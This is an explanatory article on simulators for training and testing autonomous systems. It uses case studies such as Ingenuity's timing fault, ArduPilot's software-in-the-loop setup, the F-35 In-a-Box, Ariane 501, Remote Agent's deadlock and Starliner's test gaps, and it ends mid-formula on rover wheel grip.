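# Simulators for training, testing and rehearsing autonomous systems before real operations

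## What a simulator for an autonomous system does

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within limits that people set. Examples include self-driving cars, Mars helicopters, underwater vehicles and software agents that do office work. A simulator replaces the world in which the system will act. It takes in the system's commands, calculates their effects and returns the readings that would follow. The decision-making software can then run, fail and run again without putting a vehicle or a bystander at risk.

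Real-world testing alone is usually too slow, and sometimes impossible. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that a driving system would need to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it matches human drivers' fatality rate. Software changes can require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures testers are looking for. Satellite builders cannot fully reproduce space on the ground and can rarely get a spacecraft back to fix it, as the University of York's *Using simulation* describes.

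### The closed loop

An autonomous system repeats a short cycle many times a second. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains this cycle in some detail for one such system, Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars.

1. Sense: an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, while a downward-looking camera takes 30 pictures a second.
2. Estimate: software adds up the inertial measurements to work out position, velocity and attitude. Errors pile up in such a sum, so the software also predicts where rocks and sand ripples should appear in each new picture, and uses the mismatch to correct its estimate.
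3. Decide: the control system compares the estimate with the planned flight and picks new control inputs, 500 times a second.
4. Act: the actuators and rotors carry out those inputs.
5. Update the world: the helicopter moves, different ground passes under the camera, and the next measurements change accordingly.

In a simulator, a program computes the fifth step, which happens physically on Mars, and also produces the measurements for the next round.

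The loop is closed because the system's actions change what it senses next. Recorded video doesn't respond to those actions, so if driving software brakes while processing a recording, the car in the recording carries on at its old speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that tests on recorded inputs and closed-loop tests can differ in which inputs cause failures.

Some autonomous systems make decisions that don't affect what their sensors record next. The York guide describes a satellite design that detects wildfires in its own images and sends alerts. Its decisions affect only how it handles data, so engineers could test it on stored satellite images of Oregon. A satellite that turns its camera towards a fire is harder to simulate, because each image has to match where the satellite is pointing.

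A closed loop can also go wrong when its mechanical parts work well. About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the image pipeline dropped one picture and put the wrong time on every later one. From then on, the software compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist. The helicopter rocked by more than 20 degrees but landed within about 5 metres of its target. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, largely credits the stability margin, which is the amount of error, including timing error, that a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

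### A controller that fails only when its information is late

A few lines of arithmetic can simulate a timing problem. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a drone at a fixed height, and let *e* be the height error in metres, positive when the drone is too high. At each step the controller moves the drone by *K* times the error in the opposite direction. The gain *K* is 1.2 here, so the controller overcorrects slightly.

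With an up-to-date measurement, the next error is

e(next) = e − 1.2e = −0.2e

and each error is a fifth of the one before. If the measurement arrives one step late, the controller corrects an error that has since changed:

e(next) = e − 1.2e(previous)

Both runs below start from an error of 1 metre, and in the delayed run the error before that was also 1 metre.

| Step | Error without delay (m) | Error with one step of delay (m) |
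|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.52 |
| 5 | −0.00032 | 1.912 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 1.288 |
| 7 | −0.0000128 | −1.0064 |
| 8 | 0.00000256 | −2.552 |

At step 2, the drone is already 0.2 metres too low, but the controller is still using the old reading of 1 metre too high, so it pushes the drone down by another 1.2 metres. The swings then grow from 1.4 to 1.912 to 2.552 metres.

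Without delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*, so the error dies out for any gain *K* between 0 and 2. With the delay, substituting e = zⁿ, where n counts the steps, gives z² − z + *K* = 0. When *K* is above ¼, the two roots are complex numbers of size √*K*, so the error oscillates and its swings scale by √*K* per step. They shrink if *K* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, by about 9.5% a step at *K* = 1.2.

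So every gain between 1 and 2 passes in a delay-free simulator but fails on the delayed drone. Tuning in that simulator would favour a gain of exactly 1, which removes the whole error in one step, but at that gain the delayed drone swings forever: 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … Including the delay in the simulator would expose the flaw with little extra work.

Many simulators omit the delay between an observation and the resulting action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the simulated physics moves forward only after the policy (the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps observations to actions) has returned an action. No simulated time passes while the policy computes, whereas a real robot keeps moving. The book recommends measuring the delay from sensor to actuator on the real robot, along with its variation, and reproducing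 both in simulation. Several small delays can matter together because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, perception, state estimation, policy computation, communication and actuation each contribute.

*Homeward* (2026) tested the effect of delay on a simulated robot with a gripper. Its main experiments froze the physics while the computer worked, but further experiments added a 0.25-second delay in two ways. In one, the robot held its pose during the delay. With a drifting camera, this changed the scores of one version of the method only slightly, by −3.3, −1.3 and +0.3 points. In the other, the robot did not wait and acted on observations that were 0.25 seconds old. It repeated movements it had already made, and the method cannot compensate for this.

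Cheap hardware can have substantial delays too. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured delays of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a small four-legged robot. They added a model of the average actuator delay and used a neural network that takes timing into account. The robot then walked robustly, and its gait withstood an extra 320 milliseconds of delay.

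### Four uses

People use these simulators for four purposes. The first is to train the system itself. A policy acts in the simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to improve its results.

The second is to find control flaws, such as the delayed drone's. These are faults in how a system turns what it senses into action, not broken parts. Engineers run the software through many scenarios, each with its own starting state, surroundings and events, and often connect the real onboard computer to the simulator.

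Simulators also train the people who supervise autonomous systems. Greensea IQ sells a simulator that plugs into the operator console of its Bayonet underwater robots, according to Ocean Science & Technology's *Greensea IQ Releases Bayonet AUGV Training Simulator*. Trainees practise supervising autonomous operations and driving the robot themselves.

The fourth use is rehearsal, which means simulating one planned operation shortly before carrying it out. Satellite teams can do this with a "flatsat", a satellite's components laid out on a bench. Operators send commands to the real flight software, and the team switches the radio link on and off to imitate passes over the ground station.

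One simulator can serve several of these purposes. Dynautics, which makes control systems for uncrewed vessels, said in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Dynautics Discusses Simulation AI in Uncrewed Marine Operations* that it uses its simulators to rehearse trials, train operators and plan missions.

### From the Link Trainer to simulators without a pilot

Flight simulators began as a way to train people. Edwin Link received a patent in 1931 for a "pilot maker" he had developed at his father's piano and organ factory in Binghamton, New York. Organ bellows and a motor tilted a small cockpit as the student worked the controls. Most of the early buyers were amusement parks, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Link Trainer*. In 1934, after a series of fatal accidents among pilots flying the air mail, the US Army Air Corps bought six to teach flying by instruments alone. Orders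 for thousands more came during the Second World War.

Airlines followed in the mid-1950s, and regulators gradually let simulator hours replace flying hours. *Airplane Simulator Qualification* (1991), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the steps. In 1973 a rule change let pilots use some simulators instead of an aircraft to keep up their required recent experience. In 1980 the agency let airlines use simulators for up to 100% of the required training and testing, depending on the simulator's quality, according to the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal. By 1991 there were four simulator levels, A to D, each with stricter requirements than the last.

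Aircraft designers also ran simulations without a pilot. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes simulators in which a mathematical model replaces the human. One such model represents the pilot and aircraft together, over the most important range of frequencies, as a system that adds up past errors after a delay. This is essentially the delayed drone in continuous time. The report studies the same problem in real aircraft, where oscillations arise when a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step.

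Around 1990, researchers working on autonomous underwater vehicles were connecting mission-planning software to graphical vehicle simulators. The software controlled the simulated vehicle in place of a human pilot. Researchers fed it artificial sensor data and watched how the vehicle responded to its commands.

A simulator for software has to get different things right from one for a pilot. For piloted simulators, the Research Council defines fidelity by whether what the pilot perceives produces realistic behaviour. That is why they have replica cockpits, moving platforms and even the sound of windscreen wipers. Software needs none of that, but it needs data with the same defects as real sensor data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy trained with simple random noise may fail on a real sensor, whose noise depends on the situation and is correlated from one moment to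 the next. A robot trained in plain-looking simulated rooms may get lost in a real one.

Simulators also handle time differently for pilots and software. A simulator cannot pause a pilot between control movements, so a slow computer makes the simulated aircraft respond late. The Research Council notes that this lag can cause oscillations that the real aircraft would not have. Regulators therefore limit the lag. The 1991 guidance allowed the two best levels of simulator to lag the aircraft by up to 150 milliseconds, and FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) allows 100 milliseconds for motion and instruments and 120 for the view outside. With software in the loop, the simulator can stop the clock during slow computing, which can hide a delay that the policy would have in real operation.

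### Fidelity, the gap, validation and the operating domain

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches chosen properties of the real system, judged for a stated purpose. For example, Dynautics says that absolute accuracy is not critical when it tests control software that adapts to each vessel, and that simulating a range of vessels is more useful. A simulator can match most properties of the real system and still omit one that its purpose requires. Engineers could not reproduce a well-known oscillation of the T-38 jet in a fixed-cockpit simulator because the cockpit's motion was part of the cause.

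The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and in the matching real case. If the table's delayed column represented the real drone, the delay-free simulator would be exactly right at step 1, but wrong by 1.44 metres at step 2 and by more than 2.5 metres at step 8. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a gap can mislead testers. They can gain false confidence from a simulator that is easier than reality, or waste engineering effort on false alarms when it produces failures that would not occur in reality.

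A team may dismiss an unwelcome simulation result as a false alarm. The Research Council describes an aircraft that oscillated in each of its first five flights and then, on the sixth, went into a growing pitch oscillation during a routine landing. Simulation had shown the problem beforehand, but the team dismissed it on the grounds that "pilots wouldn't fly like that".

Validation means checking a simulator against real data for its intended use. For airline simulators, the FAA compares simulator recordings with flight-test recordings, and the two must agree within set tolerances. An FAA pilot who is qualified on the aircraft also flies the simulator. Because the result depends on the intended use, a simulator submitted for Level D that misses the landing tolerances might still qualify at Level A.

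The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as weather, terrain and traffic, in which a system's makers intend it to work. Real data may cover only part of it. The 2016 rules address this in upset training, where pilots practise recovering from extreme attitudes. They require the simulator to show the instructor, during the manoeuvre, when the aircraft has left the validated range and how much confidence the underlying data justify.

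## Running the deployed software inside the simulator

The delayed drone's controller was a single line of arithmetic, but a real vehicle's control software is far larger. Engineers can connect it to a simulated world in several ways. They can write a simpler model of it. They can re-host the deployed software, which means adapting the exact version used in real operation to run on the simulator's computers. They can emulate the vehicle's processor with a program that carries out its instructions one by one, and load the same compiled file that the vehicle uses. Or they can connect the vehicle's real computer to the simulator and feed it artificial sensor signals.

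Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the deployed software against a simulated vehicle and world. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation also connects the real onboard computer or other real parts.

### What each kind of controller can reveal

Any of these set-ups can expose a poor control method, such as a gain that makes the drone overcorrect, if the simulator includes the delay. They differ more in which flaws they expose in the software itself.

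| Controller in the simulator | Timing | Memory | Interfaces | Version differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten model | Shows only the delays its author put in | Hides memory faults | Hides most faults, because the model has its own inputs and outputs | Someone must update the model after every software change |
| Re-hosted software | Shows events in the wrong order, but not slow computing on the vehicle | Shows some coding errors, but not the vehicle's memory limit | Shows mismatched messages between programs, but not faults in real connections | Someone must re-host every new release |
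| Emulated processor | Approximate, unless the emulator reproduces every clock cycle | Shows the vehicle's memory limit and data layout | Only as good as the models of the attached devices | Can run the vehicle's own file |
| Real computer, simulated sensors | Shows slow computing, but can miss rare coincidences | Shows real memory faults | Shows faults in real connections, but not in the sensors it replaces | Can run the vehicle's own file, though data files may differ |

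NASA encountered many of these differences in the late 1990s with Remote Agent, an AI program that planned and carried out activities aboard the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a series of testbeds that were increasingly similar to the spacecraft. The simplest had a commercial processor and ran seven times faster than real time. The most realistic had flight computers and spare flight hardware, and could not run faster than real time.

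New faults appeared as the team moved Remote Agent closer to the spacecraft's configuration. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, while the rest of the flight software was in C, and the two compilers arranged data in memory differently. Some functions that Lisp needed were missing on the next testbed or behaved differently there. The program also had only 32 megabytes of memory and used up to about 29 in testing, a limit that would not matter on most desktop computers.

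Real hardware made testing slow, however. The team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best testbeds. On the simplest testbeds, it could run its whole suite in about a week, including about 200 variations of the planner's starting state and goals, and it found more than 800 bugs in six months. Six failure scenarios then run on a mid-level testbed revealed no bugs. The better testbeds were still needed, because the developers had already fixed many bugs informally while moving the program onto them.

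Engineers working on the Mars Exploration Rovers also ran flight code away from flight hardware. Their testbed, RAPSSTER, directly ran the flight code that controls the rovers' attitude and pointing, instead of a model of its algorithms, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2009). Engineers could pause the code, step through it, and jump forwards or backwards in time. They could also simulate actuator faults that would have been expensive or destructive to create on the real-time testbeds. Algorithm designers could bring finished flight code back into their own tests, and they later used RAPSSTER for the Mars Science Laboratory rover too.

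### One cycle of ArduPilot's simulator

ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software for drones, boats and ground vehicles. Its firmware normally runs on the vehicle's control board, but it can also run on an ordinary computer. ArduPilot's *Simulation* explains how the firmware then exchanges data with a flight dynamics model, a program that calculates how the vehicle moves. For example, if the firmware orders a hovering drone to climb, the model calculates the drone's resulting motion.

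1. Motor output: the firmware calculates new motor settings and sends them to the physics model. A user's forum post, *SITL JSON Interface not working*, lists what the message contains: an identifying number, a frame rate, a frame count and 16 values for motors and servos.
2. Forces: the physics model converts those values into thrust. If the thrust is 10% greater than the drone's weight, the drone accelerates upwards at 0.1 × 9.81 = 0.981 metres per second squared.
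3. Motion: at 400 steps a second, each step lasts 0.0025 seconds, so the drone gains about 0.00245 metres per second of upward speed. The model updates its position and attitude in the same way.
4. Sensor values: the model sends back the time, rotation rates, acceleration, attitude and velocity. An accelerometer responds to the push of the rotors and not to gravity, so a hovering drone's reading along its downward axis is −9.81. The climbing drone's is 1.1 × −9.81, or about −10.79.
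5. Next decision: the firmware processes these values as it would process real sensor data, updates its estimate of the drone's motion, and calculates the next motor settings.

The firmware and the physics model normally take turns running, which is called lockstep, so the results do not show the effects of slow computing. The simulation also leaves out the control board's connections to its sensors. It can still reveal a reversed sign, a bad setting or a mistake in a landing sequence, because the control code is the same as on a real drone.

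The link to the simulator can have faults that a real drone does not. ArduPilot's *JSON interface*, the guide to connecting outside physics programs, describes a setting that turns lockstep off for flight simulators that keep their own time. If there is a space before the value "true", the firmware reads it as "false". Python, a popular language for such programs, adds that space by default when it writes JSON.

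### The F-35 In-a-Box

One of the largest re-hosting projects is for a piloted jet, the F-35. Its computers combine data from many sensors to help the pilot fight, and the US military needed to know how well this works against modern air defences. The threats on its outdoor test ranges were too few and too simple, so it built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland, where pilots fight together in simulated cockpits.

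Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, supplies the simulated aircraft, called F-35 In-a-Box. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* describes it as a full re-hosting of the jet's flight software. Government software adds models of weapons, enemy aircraft and missiles, and calculates how radio and infrared signals travel through clouds and around mountains.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, required 64 trials in the simulator before the F-35 could complete its initial operational testing. DOT&E's fiscal year 2021 assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, lists 11 trials of defence against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

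The trials were years late. In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work from Lockheed Martin to a government team and expected to finish in 2017. Over the next six years the schedule slipped by nearly a year each year. DOT&E attributed the delays to the team underestimating the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation.

A dispute over software rights added to the delay. Lockheed Martin said it had developed nine algorithms in F-35 In-a-Box entirely at its own expense, which would limit what the government could do with them. Defense Daily reported that a Pentagon audit agency disagreed in 2019 and that the company appealed. That November, Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 programme, said the dispute had held up the first integration of the software into the simulator, according to Host (2019) in Jane's. Trimble and Bruno put the delay at two and a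 half years in *Ongoing Legal Dispute Caused 2.5-Year F-35 System Delay*. Lockheed Martin had by then delivered the software, according to the website SDQuébec, and the Pentagon later told Defense Daily that the tests did not depend on the nine algorithms.

Even at two and a half years, the dispute would explain less than half of the roughly six-year delay. Validation took up much of the rest. In August 2020, the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Running the real flight software wasn't enough to make the simulator accurate, because the aircraft's sensors, its movements and its enemies were still models. DOT&E had warned in its 2019 assessment that without data from real flights to check those models, the simulator could mislead the people deciding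 whether to buy the jet.

In late 2022 the operational test team proposed a less traditional way to validate the simulator. It joined the validation team and took over managing the whole effort, according to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre. Officials accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots finished the last of the 64 trials on 21 September. By then the programme had built more than 900 F-35s (Breaking Defense, *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production*, 2023). The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

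The simulator also ran older software than the jets. The 2023 trials used simulator version 30S02. DOT&E pairs 30S08 with aircraft software 30R08, so 30S02 presumably matches 30R02, which test pilots had flown in 2018 and 2019. The services had received the much newer 30R07 in May 2022. Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator* (2023) reported that the rights dispute could also keep the latest software out of a second simulator, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced a settlement in April 2024 and said users could begin integrating current software.

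The supply of new F-35 In-a-Box versions is now the problem. In *F-35 Lightning II*, its assessment for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one delivery after version 40S03, due the following year. It asked for funding for a new F-35 In-a-Box with every capability release in the current modernisation programme. Each version also takes time to prepare. The team began integrating 30S08 at Patuxent River in August 2024 and planned to accredit it there only in early fiscal year 2027.

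### Ariane 501: a stand-in for the inertial unit

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket steers itself. Two identical inertial units, one active and one in reserve, measure its motion and send the results to a main computer, which swivels the engine nozzles. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the official inquiry report, traced the loss to a few lines of code:

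1. A routine for aligning the inertial units on the launch pad kept running in flight, when it no longer served any purpose.
2. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Its designers had worked with the earlier Ariane 4 in mind. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number no longer fitted.
3. The resulting error shut down the reserve unit. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had the same software, shut down for the same reason.
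4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight with much of the rocket's real equipment, but software replaced the two inertial units. A test bench can rotate a unit to stimulate its gyroscopes, but it can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration. The original plan was to put the real units in the loop and send simulated gyroscope and accelerometer signals straight into their electronics.

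The project dropped that plan in 1992, arguing that the units were already qualified by their own tests. The simulated signals would not have been precise enough to check the rocket's navigation, and only a model could imitate certain failures. The timing also didn't match, because the units worked in 1-millisecond cycles and the simulator in 6-millisecond cycles. The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system, since the project could check navigation precision separately.

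The board concluded that the simulations could have detected the failure if they had included the inertial units, and they almost certainly would have. The board was more certain that a simpler test, which nobody ran, would have exposed the fault. In that test, engineers would have put a unit on a turntable and fed it accelerations from Ariane 5's planned flight.

The project may not have needed the real units to find the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the inertial software on a computer with data from the flight, and the same chain of failures followed. A re-hosted copy could have been enough if it kept the 16-bit conversion and the shutdown. A rewritten model that used a wider number format throughout would not have reproduced the failure.

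### Remote Agent: a fault of timing

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, it failed to turn off the spacecraft's ion engine as planned. Part of the program was stuck, although the spacecraft was healthy.

The cause was a deadlock. Two threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. This happens only if the threads' steps fall in an unlucky order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the underlying mistake with a similar fault in another part of the program:

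1. One thread checks whether anything has changed and finds nothing new.
2. Before it can go to sleep, something changes and another thread sends a signal to wake it.
3. The first thread, which is not yet asleep, goes to sleep anyway.
4. It has missed the signal, and may never wake up.

The code that failed in flight lacked a "critical section", which would have prevented other threads from running between the check and the sleep.

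The deadlock never appeared in ground tests, although a member of the team said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. A rare fault can easily go undetected in that many runs. If it occurs independently in one run out of 10,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The deadlock may also have been more likely aboard the spacecraft than on the ground, since Havelund and colleagues note that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which it occurred.

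A more realistic simulation would therefore probably not have caught this fault. The best testbeds already had flight computers, and more hardware would have meant fewer runs. The number of possible orders in which threads can execute their steps also grows quickly. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run covers only one.

A model checker is a program that explores every possible order of events in a small model of the software. In 1997, two years before the flight, researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of Remote Agent's Lisp as a 500-line model. The checker found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but each check took no more than 20 seconds. After the flight, the same group picked out a suspicious piece of the code, modelled it, and found the deadlock itself, without contact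 with the team debugging Remote Agent.

A rewritten model hides most coding errors, but this one exposed a type of error that thousands of runs of the real code had missed, because the researchers left out almost everything except the interactions between threads. The model helped only with the code they applied it to, and the 1997 check didn't cover the code that later failed.

Remote Agent's engineers wrote a fix within days, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent therefore took control again with the fault uncorrected, and the team had a contingency plan in case the deadlock recurred. The software ran for six more hours and met its remaining objectives.

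### Starliner: tests in pieces

Boeing's Starliner capsule flies to the International Space Station under automatic control. Its first orbital test flight, in December 2019, had no crew. The capsule was supposed to fire its engines soon after separating from its Atlas V rocket, but it didn't fire them on time because its mission clock was wrong by 11 hours. Ground controllers got it into orbit with manual commands, but by then it had used too much fuel to reach the station.

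NASA explained that Starliner had copied the time from the rocket too early, before the final countdown. Boeing and the rocket's operator had simulated the launch together but stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the engine firing due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the test a few minutes longer would have uncovered the fault.

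Boeing had divided the mission into pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Every piece then needs a starting state. If engineers start the orbital piece with a correct clock, they erase the error that would have carried over from the launch piece, so every piece can pass its test and the complete mission can still fail.

The mistake led engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a second fault, this one in the thruster controller for the service module, which the capsule drops before re-entry. The controller needs one map of thrusters and valves while the module is attached and another after it separates, but it had only the first. As a result, the discarded module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

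Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator, a simulated version of the whole controller box, while the real controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the software passed. During the flight, with the real controller back in the laboratory, engineers repeated the sequence and identified the fault. They sent up a correction about three hours before landing, SpaceNews reported.

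Fuller simulation would thus have caught both faults. The evidence is stronger for the thruster map, because engineers ran the fuller test, whereas the evidence for the clock is Mulholland's account of what a longer test would have shown.

The official review found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reported that 21 of the review's 80 final recommendations concerned testing and simulation. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. Boeing later simulated an entire mission with NASA's flight controllers. According to SpaceDaily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation*, the simulation started at the point 26 hours before launch, early enough to include the moment when the clock had gone wrong.

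These tests dealt with software, but Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, had other problems. NASA (2026) gave the flight its most serious mishap classification. Investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

### When the software and the test share a mistake

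Engineers usually derive both the software and its tests from written requirements, so if a requirement is wrong, software that meets it can still pass. Testing the real code instead of a rewritten model, or using flight hardware instead of a desktop computer, does not correct the requirement.

Several of Ariane's requirements were wrong for Ariane 5. The alignment routine kept running after lift-off because Ariane 4 had needed it to. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the routine let the team restart without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the units. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Launch preparations were different for Ariane 5, which did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

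The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification. The unit's own tests followed the specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

The shutdown was also deliberate, because the specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software error. The designers assumed that a random hardware fault had caused the error and that the reserve unit would take over. A tester who triggered an error in one unit would have seen its processor stop and the main computer switch to the reserve, and would have recorded a pass. The test would have relied on the designers' assumption that only one unit would fail at a time.

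Starliner's missing thruster map had a similar origin. Mulholland said the controller's interface documents had left out the need for a second map. Anyone who built an emulator from those documents would have had no reason to include the second map.

The range of test scenarios can also rest on assumptions. Remote Agent's testers assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. This was one of several reasons the planner, though it worked correctly, sometimes failed to find a plan in time. The team discovered these cases only a few months before the flight, and outside its formal tests.

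The Ariane board recommended that engineers list every hidden assumption in the code about the values it receives and compare these assumptions with the equipment's limits. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and using reviewers from outside the project. Closed-loop tests also help when testers judge them by the outcome, so that a rocket that leaves its course fails the test even if every component met its specification.

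But that works only if the simulated physics is right. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft needs to gain 10 metres per second, and both its software and the simulator assume a thrust of 100 newtons. The software fires the engine for 100 seconds, and the simulated spacecraft gains the required speed. If the real engine produces only 90 newtons, the real spacecraft gains only 9 metres per second. The simulation would show the correct speed whether the software was re-hosted, run on an emulated processor or run on a connected flight computer, so someone has to measure the real engine to find the mistake.

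## Modelling the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic around it

A wrong value for engine thrust is an error in the vehicle model, which is one part of a simulated world. Other parts calculate what the sensors detect, how the ground supports the wheels and what other road users do.

### How the vehicle moves

Vehicle models start from Newton's laws. In simple form,

m × dv/dt = F

I × dω/dt = M

The total force *F* changes the velocity *v* of a vehicle of mass *m*. In the same way, the total torque *M* changes its rotation rate *ω* about one axis, and the moment of inertia *I* is its resistance to turning. (Rotation in three dimensions adds further terms.) Like ArduPilot's physics model, the simulator works out the forces and then moves the vehicle forward by a short time step Δt:

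v(next) = v + (F/m) × Δt

position(next) = position + v(next) × Δt

Some simulators leave out forces and use a kinematic model, in which speed and steering angle directly determine the vehicle's path. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) adds one to a traffic simulator. In such a model, a car travelling at speed *v*, with its axles *L* metres apart and its front wheels turned by an angle δ, accelerates sideways at *v*² × tan δ / *L*. If *L* is 2.7 metres and δ is 5 degrees, the sideways acceleration is 0.8 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second, which any car can manage, but 13 metres per second squared at 20 metres per second, which is more than ordinary road tyres can provide.

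Real tyres can't provide that much lateral acceleration. Their limit is roughly μ × g, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the limit is about 7.8 m/s², so a real car would slide off the road at the bend the kinematic car gets around.

A dynamic model includes tyre forces, which are hard to calculate from scratch, so engineers measure them and store the results in a table. Suppose a test gives a sideways force of 2,000 newtons when the tyre points 2 degrees away from its direction of travel, 3,500 at 4 degrees and 4,200 at 6 degrees. For 5 degrees, the simulator can use the value halfway between the last two, 3,850 newtons, which is probably close.

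The tyre data stop at a slip angle of 6 degrees. A program that extends the last straight line in the data would calculate a side force of 5,600 newtons at 10 degrees. But if the tyre carries a load of 5,500 newtons and the coefficient of friction (μ) is 0.8, it can't provide more than 4,400. Extending an aircraft's lift and drag tables can cause the same kind of error, because lift falls once a wing stalls. This is why the FAA warns about using simulators outside their valid range in upset training.

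Vehicle models often take much shorter time steps than simulated sensors do. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) connected CarSim, a detailed model of tyres, suspension and shifting weight, to the driving simulator CARLA. CarSim calculated the car's motion 2,000 times a second, while CARLA drew the view 30 times a second.

### What the sensors measure

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A simulator imitates this with ray casting, which follows a straight line from the sensor in the direction of each pulse and finds the first surface the line meets. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above a flat road and one beam points 2 degrees downwards, the beam meets the road after 1.8 / sin 2°, or about 52 metres. If braking tips the car's nose down by half a degree, the distance shrinks to about 41 metres, so an inaccurate suspension model can make the simulated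 lidar data wrong too.

Real lidar also loses some pulses, for example when a surface reflects too little light. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator that learns from recordings when this happens. A small neural network predicts how bright the return is and whether the sensor misses it, using the distance, the angle at which the beam meets the surface, which of the lidar's lasers fired, and learned features of the surface.

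Simple ray casting also treats a laser beam as infinitely thin, so it can't reproduce the false points that a real beam can create at the edges of objects. *Recent Developments in the ROAMS Planetary Rover Simulation Environment* (Jain, Balaram and colleagues, 2004) describes such points in a laser scan that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) made of a test area. The beam was about 22 millimetres wide at 10 metres. At the edge of a brick, part of it hit the brick and the rest hit whatever was behind, which produced a "shroud" of false points in the air. A simulator could come closer to this result by tracing several rays per pulse instead of one and combining them.

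For cameras, the simulator renders an image by calculating the colour of each pixel from the shapes and textures in view, the light and the properties of the lens. ROAMS, JPL's rover simulator, could place the sun in the right part of the Martian sky, but in 2004 it still left out lens distortion and the blurring of out-of-focus objects. Its developers tested pairs of rendered images with JPL's stereo vision software, which recovered the distances to rocks.

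The simulator then adds errors to these clean readings. Random noise is the easiest to add, but other errors can do more harm. A gyroscope that always reads 0.01 degrees per second too high produces a heading error of 0.6 degrees after a minute, while random errors largely cancel out. Dropouts also tend to cluster. Glare, for example, can easily blind a real camera for ten pictures in a row. If the simulator instead gives each picture an independent 1% chance of going missing, the chance that ten given pictures in a row all go missing is 1 in 10²⁰.

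### Wheels on soil

ROAMS used scans of real ground, simple shapes defined by formulas, such as a constant slope, and randomly generated landscapes with chosen rock sizes and densities.

ROAMS assumes that each wheel touches the ground at a single point. The ground acts like a spring, pushing back harder as the wheel sinks, until the forces balance. This determines how much of the rover's weight each wheel carries. The maximum grip is then

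grip = c × A + N × tan φ

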